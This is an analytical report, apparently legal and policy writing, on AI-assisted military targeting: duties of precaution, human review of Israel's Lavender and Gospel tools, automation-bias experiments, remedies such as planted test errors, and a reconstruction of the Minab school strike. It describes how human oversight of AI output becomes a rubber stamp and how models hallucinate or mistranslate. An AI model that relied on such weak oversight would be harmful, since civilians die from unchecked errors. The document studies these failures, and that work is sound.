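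The reply is right about the fresh intercept, since the error rate for stale records is a reason to look for recent evidence, and this folder has some. The objection about honest testing is weaker. Wolf regards measuring the error rate as the first possible precaution, so a force does not escape the duty by staying ignorant. Human Rights Watch goes further in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), arguing that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand. It also finds that adoption is outpacing testing.

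A known error probably creates a duty to make the specific check that would expose it, if the check takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent. If the error comes from old records, the check is to find a recent observation. General instructions to "be careful with AI output" would not satisfy this duty. If no check exposes the error, the force may have to use a different method for that class of target. Wolf adds that this method need not rely on people alone, because software is not inherently less accurate.

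### Hours saved by the tool

An analyst might need eight hours to read the forty reports on the workshop, while a model summarizes them in minutes. Must the staff use some of the time the model saves for verification?

The argument that the staff must open the reports that matter follows from the definition of feasible. The Manual ties precautions to what "time and other circumstances permit", and the tool gives the staff more time. If opening the three reports takes an hour, a staff that has just saved nearly eight hours can't plausibly claim it had no time.

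The saved hours also have military uses, however. Wolf treats the loss of resources that could have gained an advantage elsewhere as a legitimate consideration against a precaution. The staff might use the hours to find a launcher before it fires on a city, or to verify another target for which the evidence is weaker. Article 57 does not require a fixed share of every efficiency gain to be used to protect civilians. Such a rule would be odd, because it would demand more of a staff that had become faster than of one that had always been fast.

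This objection rules out a fixed share, but it overlooks that some of the eight hours of reading served as verification. Someone who read all forty reports would have noticed that thirty repeated the same old entry. An officer who receives only the summary avoids the tedious reading but loses that check. The staff should at least replace it for the claims on which the identification depends. For the workshop, an hour spent reading the original reports would restore most of the check and still save the staff seven hours.

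### Can failing to use a model breach the duty?

The same reasoning can count against a force that avoids the technology. Suppose a model would find the business licence in the thirty-first document, and human reviewers usually miss it. An argument that the force has a duty to use the model could start from an Articles of War post on automation, which observes that the meaning of "feasible" has kept pace with new ways of gathering and synthesising data. For example, nobody would now excuse a planner who had satellite images and chose not to look at them.

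Lawyers have argued about precision-guided bombs in much the same way. Quéguiner concludes that states need not buy the most precise weapons, but must use those they own when practically possible. He acknowledges that most legal writers leave the choice of weapon to the attacker. Some object that a duty to use advanced equipment would hold richer armies to a higher standard. He answers that the law exists to protect civilians, and that "feasible" already makes the standard depend on what each side has.

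The comparison favours a duty to use software in one respect. An air force may save a limited stock of guided bombs for the targets that need them most, but a model can be reused. However, staff have limited time to check its warnings. Suppose human review leaves 20 wrong identifications among 1,000 planned targets. A checking model finds 12 of them but also raises 100 false alarms, and each warning takes an hour to resolve. The force spends 112 hours preventing 12 mistaken strikes, or about nine hours per strike. That is clearly worthwhile for fixed sites but useless for a truck that leaves in ten minutes. With 10,000 false alarms, the answer could change even for fixed sites.

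The main argument against a duty to use a model as a checker today is the lack of evidence. No published test shows how often a model catches contradictions in intelligence files, and an untested checker might make reviewers less careful. A commander can hardly breach the law by declining to use a tool whose benefit nobody has measured. This may change as measurements improve. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that AI is making the law's vaguer terms more mechanical and objective. If so, a proven checker could become part of what "everything feasible" means, much as reconnaissance did.

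If a force trusts a model enough to help write nominations, there seems to be a strong reason to have it list the evidence against each one too. The model already has the same folder open, so this would take almost no extra effort, and using it only to build the case for a strike would be difficult to defend. An answer of "no conflicts found" should still carry little weight until someone has tested how reliable such answers are.

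### When the commander sets the pace

Human Rights Watch warns that forces using AI can attack so quickly, and so many targets at once, that meaningful precautions become "difficult or impossible". This creates a legal puzzle, because the duty to take precautions covers only feasible ones, and a commander might seem to escape it by moving fast enough.

Suppose 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day. With 100 nominations a day, they have two hours for each. If a tool raises the number to 1,000 and the commander wants all of them struck, the reviewers have 12 minutes for each. The commander can then truthfully say there was no time to open the original reports.

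The best defence of the commander is that speed has military value. Striking many sites at once can stop an enemy from dispersing its launchers and save the attacker's own troops and civilians. The definition of "feasible" refers to the circumstances at the time and makes no exception for circumstances the attacker created. Wolf also counts slower operations and delayed launches among the military disadvantages that states may weigh.

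But the commander still has to weigh those drawbacks. The duty of constant care covers operations as a whole, which on Quéguiner's reading should include the decision to order 1,000 strikes in a day with staff for 100. Speed also matters more for some targets than for others. The need to hit the launchers before they scatter may justify haste, but the repair shed cannot move. A commander could strike the well-verified and urgent targets first and leave doubtful fixed sites for a later day. An attacker who chooses when a war begins has usually had months to check such sites.

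A commander who sets the tempo of a campaign can therefore cite lack of time for further verification only by showing the advantage of striking that particular target quickly, not just that the campaign as a whole was moving quickly.

An article in the legal journal JUSTICE describes a version of this criticism made against Israel's forces, that relying on rapid machine suggestions falls short of exhausting all feasible means of verification. It also gives the Israeli answer, that AI is used only to gather intelligence early in the targeting process, with corroboration and oversight later. This answer is sound in principle, because a fast first stage does no harm if the later stages are thorough. But it depends on whether the capacity for corroboration and oversight grew with the number of suggestions. Written procedures can't show this, so an investigator needs the number of targets, the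 number of reviewers and the hours they worked.

### Questions for the record of a strike

The answers should come from records made before the strike, since an explanation written afterwards may describe checks that nobody considered at the time.

1. *When did anyone last observe what the target was being used for?* A satisfactory answer gives the date of the observation, separately from the date of the report or database entry, and explains why the staff thought the use had continued.
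2. *Which further checks did the staff consider, and why did they stop?* The record should name the checks and tie each refusal to time, access, sensors or risk to forces. It should also explain why the remaining evidence was enough to attack.
3. *Who set the deadline?* A good answer identifies an event outside the attacker's control, such as a launcher preparing to fire, or the specific military gain from striking this target that day.
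4. *What did the staff know about the tool's errors on targets like this one?* They should be able to produce the model version, a test result for similar sites with similarly old records, and the extra check they adopted because of it. If no test existed, the record should show that the identification stood without the model.
5. *What replaced the reading that the model did?* The reviewer should find the names of the people who opened the original reports, a list of the reports they opened, and the time they had for each target.
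6. *Did anyone use the available tools to look for evidence against the nomination?* The record should contain the search, its results and a person's decision on each conflict, or a reason for not searching, such as a measured flood of false alarms.
7. *Would another hour or weapon have spared people if the identification was wrong?* The answer should compare at least one alternative and state what it would have cost militarily.
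8. *Who could have stopped the attack after approval?* The record should name that person, show when they last received new information about the target, and state what would have led them to cancel.
9. *Had the same kind of mistake happened before?* Quéguiner argues that repeated failures oblige a force to adjust its precautions. A satisfactory answer lists the earlier incidents, the change that followed, and evidence that the staff applied it to this strike.

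## What human review catches and misses

Armed forces usually respond to worries about an unreliable targeting tool by saying that a person checks its output. Admiral Cooper said this about Iran, and the Israeli military says it about Gaza. Would-be regulators also rely on human review. Solomon's policy memo, *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, would let a language model help nominate or rank targets only if a designated official approves its output and documents the approval. In a crisis, the official would log the prompt, the output and a brief justification. This log would show that someone approved the output, but not whether they could have spotted an error in it.

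Suppose 10 of every 100 nominations are wrong. If the reviewer catches eight of them, two get through, and the tool may well be acceptable. If the reviewer catches none, the review has added only a signature. The reviewer's catch rate depends on four conditions:

- The reviewer needs time to open the evidence. Finding the slatted crates at Building 14, the fictional warehouse, meant reading a footage report to the end.
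- They need information that did not come from the tool, because a paragraph can't reveal what it left out.
- They need the skill to recognise an error, such as enough Arabic to notice a bad translation.
- They must be free to refuse. A reviewer who notices the error but has to supply 50 targets by evening may approve it anyway.

If any one of these four is missing, reviewers can catch almost no errors, however good the other three are. Officers who worked with Israel's targeting tools in Gaza have described a review that lacked most of the four.

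### Lavender and the Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings, and Lavender rates people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. In an article last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests which physical objects an analyst should research.

The fullest account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call. The software learns the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists characteristics such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing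 address often, and getting a new phone every few months. People set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. An intelligence officer described the system similarly to the Associated Press (AP) in the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, adding that the rating also draws on family ties and intercepted calls.

No report describes either tool as a language model. Both are scoring systems, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often a language model would misreport what is in a target folder. The officers' accounts are useful here as evidence about the reviewers.

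### The officers' account

The six intelligence officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call had all served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. All are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts.

In earlier wars, they said, an officer who wanted to kill a particular person had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior militant, then find out where he lived and when he was home. The list held a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that it was right about 90% of them, and the army approved its general use. From then on, officers were essentially to treat a high rating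 as an order, without having to ask what it was based on or read the raw intelligence.

Four of the officers said Lavender marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually from the voice. The military wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had made a mistake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from supplying a stamp of approval.

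Checking for a man's voice can reveal that a militant has given his phone to his wife, but not that he has given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

The length of the list may explain why the army settled for 20 seconds per name. At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took an hour, 20 reviewers working ten hours a day would need about six months.

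The sample of several hundred people was a reasonable thing to collect, and it is more testing than most accounts of wartime AI mention. Because staff drew it from people whom Lavender had already selected, the 10% is a share of nominations, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes on a list of 37,000. But there are three reasons to think that the real share was higher:

- According to the officers, the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas". This is broader than membership of its military wing, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A police officer could count as a correct answer and still be a civilian.
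- The threshold moved. On days without enough targets, B. said, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and Lavender then began to mark civil defence workers and police officers. An accuracy figure from one threshold does not apply to a lower one.
- People in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, and that operators can't always see it happening.

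A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included some civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives, so the software learned to treat a civilian pattern of phone calls as suspicious.

Later steps could have caught some of these mistakes, but the officers' account suggests that they rarely did. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his family home, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night. If the program tracked the same phone that had produced the rating, its alert could not verify the identification. If the phone now belonged to the militant's brother, the alert would send the bombers to the brother's house and seem to confirm the identification.

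The rules on harm to civilians did not slow the process much either. Two officers said the army allowed a fixed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without judging proportionality case by case. Three said the air force used only unguided bombs against these men, to save expensive ones. The investigation also reports that software miscounted the people in the houses and that the target was sometimes not at home.

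The officers disagree on some points. One, E., said the army stopped bombing junior militants en masse after a week or two. But the army reportedly approved Lavender's general use about two weeks in, and another source said it added everyone on Lavender's list to the trackers some weeks after that. The 37,000 figure is the list's size at its peak, and nobody has published how many of those people the army attacked, though B. spoke of "thousands".

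Two of the officers defended the method. One said that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on senior commanders, but that the army could accept the margin of error for junior militants. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, because the Kabul strike shows that fear of another attack can distort people's judgement. But people under the same pressures set Lavender's threshold, so the machine did not remove the problem. The argument about junior militants conflicts with Schmitt and Schauss's sliding scale. A junior militant's death is worth less to the army, so the scale requires an attacker to be more certain before killing him.

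### The Israeli military's account

The IDF denies most of this. In an April 2024 statement, which The Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also denies using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

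According to the IDF's own article, a trained analyst must examine the sources behind a tool's suggestion and reach an independent conclusion. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of proportionality. Under the same procedure, neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

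As written, this is a good procedure, because it involves two intelligence officers and a commander and requires the analyst to go back to the sources, as the check of Building 14 did. Both accounts could be largely true, since the IDF is describing its rules and the officers described what they did in a particular few weeks. The IDF gives no figures for the number of analysts, the minutes they spent on each target or the share of suggestions they turned down, which would do the most to settle the matter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the press reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

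The denial that Lavender predicts anything is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, but stressed that people make the decisions. +972 and Local Call obtained footage of the lecture and the slides. The IDF's language has become more cautious. In December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time.

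RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that early in the war, the IDF described its goal for the Gospel as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's. A match is evidence that the recommendation is right if the analyst studied the building before seeing the machine's recommendation. But if analysts see the recommendation first, a perfect record of matches could equally mean that they approve whatever appears on the screen.

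Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that the tools made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. According to Anadolu's summary of the investigation, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), the army's chief of staff told the cabinet 48 hours into the bombing that his forces had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets. By day 35 the army had announced 15,000, or about 430 a day. If the exchange took place as described, the demand for higher numbers came from the top of the government, and a reviewer who refused targets was working against it.

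*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak by the German news site netzpolitik.org, discusses a legal analysis which concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Under the reading of the law set out earlier, whether the human review meets the standard depends largely on which account of it is right. An officer can meet the standard by treating a rating as a lead and then building a case from the sources, but listening to a voice for 20 seconds gives the officer no reasonable basis for believing that a particular man is a fighter, even though nine in ten of the others may be.

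### Israel's language models

Israel's intelligence services use language models, though the public record ties them more closely to arrests than to air strikes. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that Unit 8200 was building a large language model from intercepted conversations. Three security sources confirmed the project, and one source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. The officer who presented himself as the project's lead said in a lecture that existing models could handle only standard written Arabic, not spoken dialects. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. It was unclear whether the army had deployed it, and nothing published since seems to have settled that.

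The sources expected officers to ask the model about named people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. He also warned that such models sometimes hallucinate. An invented meeting would be a serious mistake in a targeting file, because contact with militants can raise a person's rating.

Unit 8200 was already using smaller language models to sort intercepts, transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. One source described a model that picks out Palestinians whose words suggest "troublemaking". Commanders in the West Bank can now read intercepts in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres. This saves a great deal of time, but it removes the one person in the chain who could have noticed a mistranslation.

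*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), another version of the AP investigation, includes an Israeli intelligence officer's account of targeting mistakes that relied on wrong machine translations into Hebrew. He had seen these mistakes even though the IDF requires an Arabic speaker to review any translated conversation used to identify a target. Hearing the original audio takes an extra step, which a hurried officer can skip. Transcription can also introduce errors, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model Whisper sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke. The Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October attack, and much of it was for transcription and translation.

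The same officer said the system had once misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. The AP does not specify which software was at fault, and its sources said it is extremely hard to trace an error to AI because officers combine its output with so much other intelligence. In November 2023, for example, an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother in a car. A second source confirmed to the AP that the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped to choose the target.

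### What carries over to a language model

The pressures on Lavender's reviewers would apply equally to people reviewing a language model's nominations. One is speed. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the AP that up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single air strike, and that the military was now approving hundreds a week. He thinks some people may be lazy and others may be afraid of contradicting the machine and being wrong. Over-reliance has also been reported at US Central Command, so the problem is probably not limited to one military.

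However, a written explanation may discourage further checking more than a numerical rating does. An officer who sees "87" knows that he has not been given a reason, while one who reads that a man "met a brigade commander twice in May and changed phones the next day" has apparently been given two. Probasco and colleagues raise a related concern that conversational systems can encourage operators to think of the software as something like a human companion and to use it for tasks it has not been tested for.

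A language model can also cite the report behind each sentence, which Lavender, as the officers described it, could not do. A reviewer can open the two reports about the meetings in a few minutes, whereas reviewing a rating built from hundreds of characteristics would require substantial research. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers do open the reports.

### Experiments on reviewers

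Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking *automation bias*. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that are not in the machine's output. A reviewer could therefore miss both of the Building 14 faults, since the model's paragraph called the place a depot and left out the fact that the guard post was missing.

The best-known study in a military setting is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, offered them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If this holds for soldiers, a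 short introductory course could make them more likely to over-rely on AI. But the participants were members of the public, no lives depended on their answers, and the advice was a label rather than a written argument.

Expertise helps reviewers catch wrong suggestions, but experts still miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%. Wrong suggestions nearly halved the experts' accuracy even though they could see the image themselves and were trained to read it.

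The closest equivalent for language models is a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025). In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

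The trial resembles target review in that the doctors were professionals reading a written file, had other sources to consult, and knew that models make mistakes. It somewhat overstates the harm, because the comparison group had good advice. Some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of that help rather than doctors being misled. With only 44 doctors, the exact figure is also uncertain.

#### Do explanations and citations help?

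An explanation generally seems to make an answer more persuasive to a reviewer, whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with answers from a language model, and varied what came with the answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

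Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A two-page case for striking the missile-truck workshop may therefore convince a reviewer more than a two-line case, even if it is no more likely to be correct.

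In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had eighty people check factual claims, some with a language model's explanation and some with passages from a search engine. People using the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Having the model argue both for and against the claim reduced this overreliance but did not clearly beat the search passages. Showing people both the explanation and the passages was no better than showing the passages alone.

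That last finding complicates the design of nomination forms, because reviewers who get the model's paragraph with the reports attached may be no more accurate than reviewers who get only the reports, at least when there are few enough to read. With 40 reports, the reviewer probably needs the model to find the important ones. The experiments suggest asking it for passages to read before asking it for a conclusion.

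On this evidence, citations help reviewers more than explanations do, because they give reviewers sources they can open. But they don't help with a document the model failed to cite, and a reviewer who sees a row of references may feel that the checking has already been done.

### Remedies, and the evidence for them

#### An independent second look

Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong and each reviewer catches half the errors they see. The first reviewer leaves five. A second reviewer who works independently should leave two or three, but one who reads the same paragraph and misses the same errors for the same reasons leaves all five.

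The evidence suggests that adding a second person does little to prevent errors caused by relying on automation. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation and just as likely to miss a problem it failed to report. Training specifically about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of problems they missed.

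The second reviewer therefore needs to start from different material. A force could give that person the reports without the model's paragraph or the first reviewer's decision, and ask what the building is. This takes nearly as much work as doing the identification by hand, so it makes most sense for the few claims on which the identification depends. The Israeli procedure could work this way only if the approving officer reads the sources and not just the analyst's conclusion.

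#### Minimum review times

A rule requiring reviewers to spend at least, say, 30 minutes on each nomination before approving it would have prevented the 20-second check. Its main benefit, though, would probably be to limit the pace of a campaign. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day could approve at most 400 nominations a day, so a commander who wanted 1,000 would have to find more reviewers or choose among the targets.

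People may not use the time well. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice about replacing ingredients in meals. Some of the 199 participants had to wait for the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

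For target review, requiring reviewers to write down an answer before they see the model's seems better than only making them wait, because it leaves a record and because a reviewer may not spend a delay thinking about the evidence. If a reviewer writes "probably a fruit warehouse" after reading the reports and changes it to "depot" after reading the model's paragraph, an investigator can ask what changed their mind.

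#### Planted errors

Airport screening software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into an X-ray image of a bag to test whether security staff notice it. A military force could test its reviewers the same way by slipping target nominations with known faults into their queue.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did, because people who rarely find anything stop looking carefully. A more accurate model could therefore make its reviewers less reliable, although the total number of mistakes would probably still fall. In later experiments, the same group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback restored much of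 the lost performance.

Planted errors also measure the catch rate. If reviewers find 15 of 30 planted errors, the best estimate is 50%, with a plausible range from about 31% to 69%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is far more than anyone has published about the officers who reviewed Lavender's output. The hand-checked sample in Gaza tested only the machine. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as an old record given as current, or the test will overstate the reviewers' catch rate. A false nomination must never reach an aircraft, so the system has to remove each one as soon as the reviewer decides, and someone has to verify the removal.

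#### Displayed uncertainty

The easiest remedy is to include the model's level of confidence in its answers. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, *“I'm Not Sure, But...”* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI system. When the system's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still relied on the system too much. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people judged a model's reliability more accurately when the wording of its explanations matched its internal confidence.

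This works only if the model's output expresses doubt where the evidence is weak. If the model treats a nine-year-old database entry as reliable, its output will express no doubt about the workshop, and a reviewer who has learned to look for expressions of doubt may pay even less attention to a sentence without one. Lavender is also a warning, because it displayed a graded rating for every person, a kind of stated uncertainty, and the army accepted lower ratings when it ran short of targets.

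Planted errors therefore seem the best use of effort, because they keep reviewers alert and show whether the other remedies work. An independent second look is worth the effort for the claims that matter most. Minimum review times mainly restrain commanders. Displaying uncertainty is easy to add, but a force should not rely on it alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from aviation, medicine and members of the public answering questions online, so the effects could be much larger or smaller among targeting staff.

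#### Freedom to refuse

None of these remedies helps a reviewer who finds an error but is afraid to report it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. The incentives were the opposite in B.'s account, where his superiors shouted for more targets and nobody had to answer for a wrong one.

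An investigator can use the refusal rate to check whether human review is catching errors. If 10% of a tool's nominations are wrong and a reviewer catches half of these, he should refuse about five in every hundred. The chance that he would approve all of the first hundred is about 0.6%. A long run of approvals therefore means that the tool is much better than its test results, that the reviewer is missing nearly every error, or that he does not feel able to refuse. Planting errors can distinguish the first explanation from the other two, and interviewing the reviewer privately may show which of those two is right.

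## The Minab school strike, step by step

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At least 157 people died, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been part of the base, and American records still listed it that way. Like the fictional workshop, the case involves a fixed building, an old database entry and new occupants.

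The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ruled out publication before the elections on 3 November.

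### The evidence and where it comes from

The fullest inside account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, whose sources include officials involved in the Pentagon's review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has compiled the most careful record of the deaths. Just Security's legal analysis from March, *When Intelligence Fails*, gathers the early reporting on the building's history.

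In the table, "documented" means that outsiders can check the fact against images, video or a list of names, and "anonymous" means that unnamed officials told it to reporters.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base | Documented |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Documented |
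| 2019 | An analyst records the changes in a system with no link to the targeting database | Anonymous |
| Before the strike | Warnings go unheeded | Anonymous |
| Before the strike | US Central Command takes coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) record that still labels the building military | Anonymous |
| Before the strike | Maven returns the site as a recommended first-day target | Anonymous |
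| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school while children are inside | Documented |
| Hours later | Some Pentagon staff know that the United States hit the school | Anonymous |
| 19 May 2026 | Admiral Brad Cooper says the inquiry has "correlated" the strike with a US missile | Official |
| October 2026 | Airwars' list reaches 157 named dead, 123 of them children | Documented |

The only official entry is vague. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) treats Cooper's remark as a concession, but Airwars does not count it as an admission of civilian harm. President Trump's statements were worse. In March, he said Iran had hit the school, and he later told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk striking the base next door, and munitions experts thought the fragments were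 consistent with a Tomahawk. Just Security points out that only the United States is known to fire Tomahawks in this war.

An investigator who trusted official statements more than anonymous ones would therefore have started from a false account. But several unnamed officials who describe the same unreleased review are closer to one source than to several. They may also have interests of their own, since an officer who skipped a check has a reason to blame the software.

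### 2013 to 2019: an outdated record

Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the building and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted pink and blue. Bloomberg, working from commercial images, concluded that the changes were complete by 2017. By either account, the building had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years when the missiles hit. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

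The first check to fail was keeping the target record up to date. Targets are routinely rechecked every five years, so if this site had a target folder throughout, at least one recheck should have come due between 2017 and the war. Any image from those years would have shown the playground.

A better database would have helped most at this stage. It could have recorded when someone last observed what each building was used for, and warned staff when that observation was too old. More analysts would also have helped, particularly because human intelligence from southern Iran was limited. Software that compared each year's image with the last would probably have detected that the watchtowers were gone, so a language model was not necessary.

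Bloomberg's sources said that one analyst did notice in 2019 and logged remarks about the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database for targeting. The people who assembled the strike never saw them. The remarks seem never to have reached anyone who could act on them, unlike an analyst's concerns before the Belgrade embassy bombing, which nobody heeded.

Better reasoning would not have solved this, because a model that searches only the targeting database cannot retrieve a remark stored elsewhere. If an officer had asked it whether any report cast doubt on the site, it could have answered "no" and still accurately reflected the sources it searched. Extra reviewers would have faced the same obstacle unless they knew the second system existed. The solution required either a link between the two systems or a way for the analyst to put a hold on the target.

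According to Newsweek, the causes that officials have described to reporters include outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and ignored warnings. A warning to recheck old intelligence is different from a warning that this building might be a school, and the difference matters a good deal for the legal assessments.

### The target list

Central Command officers reportedly created the strike coordinates from the DIA's record without checking that record against current imagery. The site then went into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

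Just Security places the main failure in target development, the second phase of the joint targeting cycle. Doctrine requires officers to review intelligence from all sources rather than accept an existing label. Under the Joint Chiefs' rule on intelligence cut-off dates, staff should also have taken the site off the target list. The cut-off Central Command had set is not public, nor is whether staff counted from the last observation of the building or from the last edit to its record.

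Several later checks depended on the same label, so they could not expose the error:

- A lawyer who reviews a target works from the folder. Just Security notes that a legal review based on the DIA's classification would not have revealed the problem.
- Staff start a no-strike list by searching for records with protected codes. If the school's only record had a military code, the search would have missed it.
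- The collateral damage method does not normally count people inside a target that the folder describes as purely military. The casualty estimate for Minab is not public, but on that label it could have come out very low.
- Maven's recommendation added little evidence about the building. If the old label was its basis, the site would have ranked just as high whether sailors or schoolchildren were inside.

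Four approvals of this kind can look like strong corroboration even when they all rest on one database entry. Völkerrechtsblog's *lessons learned from the minab school strike* similarly argues that, if staff used Maven, the verification required by law fell short when the system classified the object.

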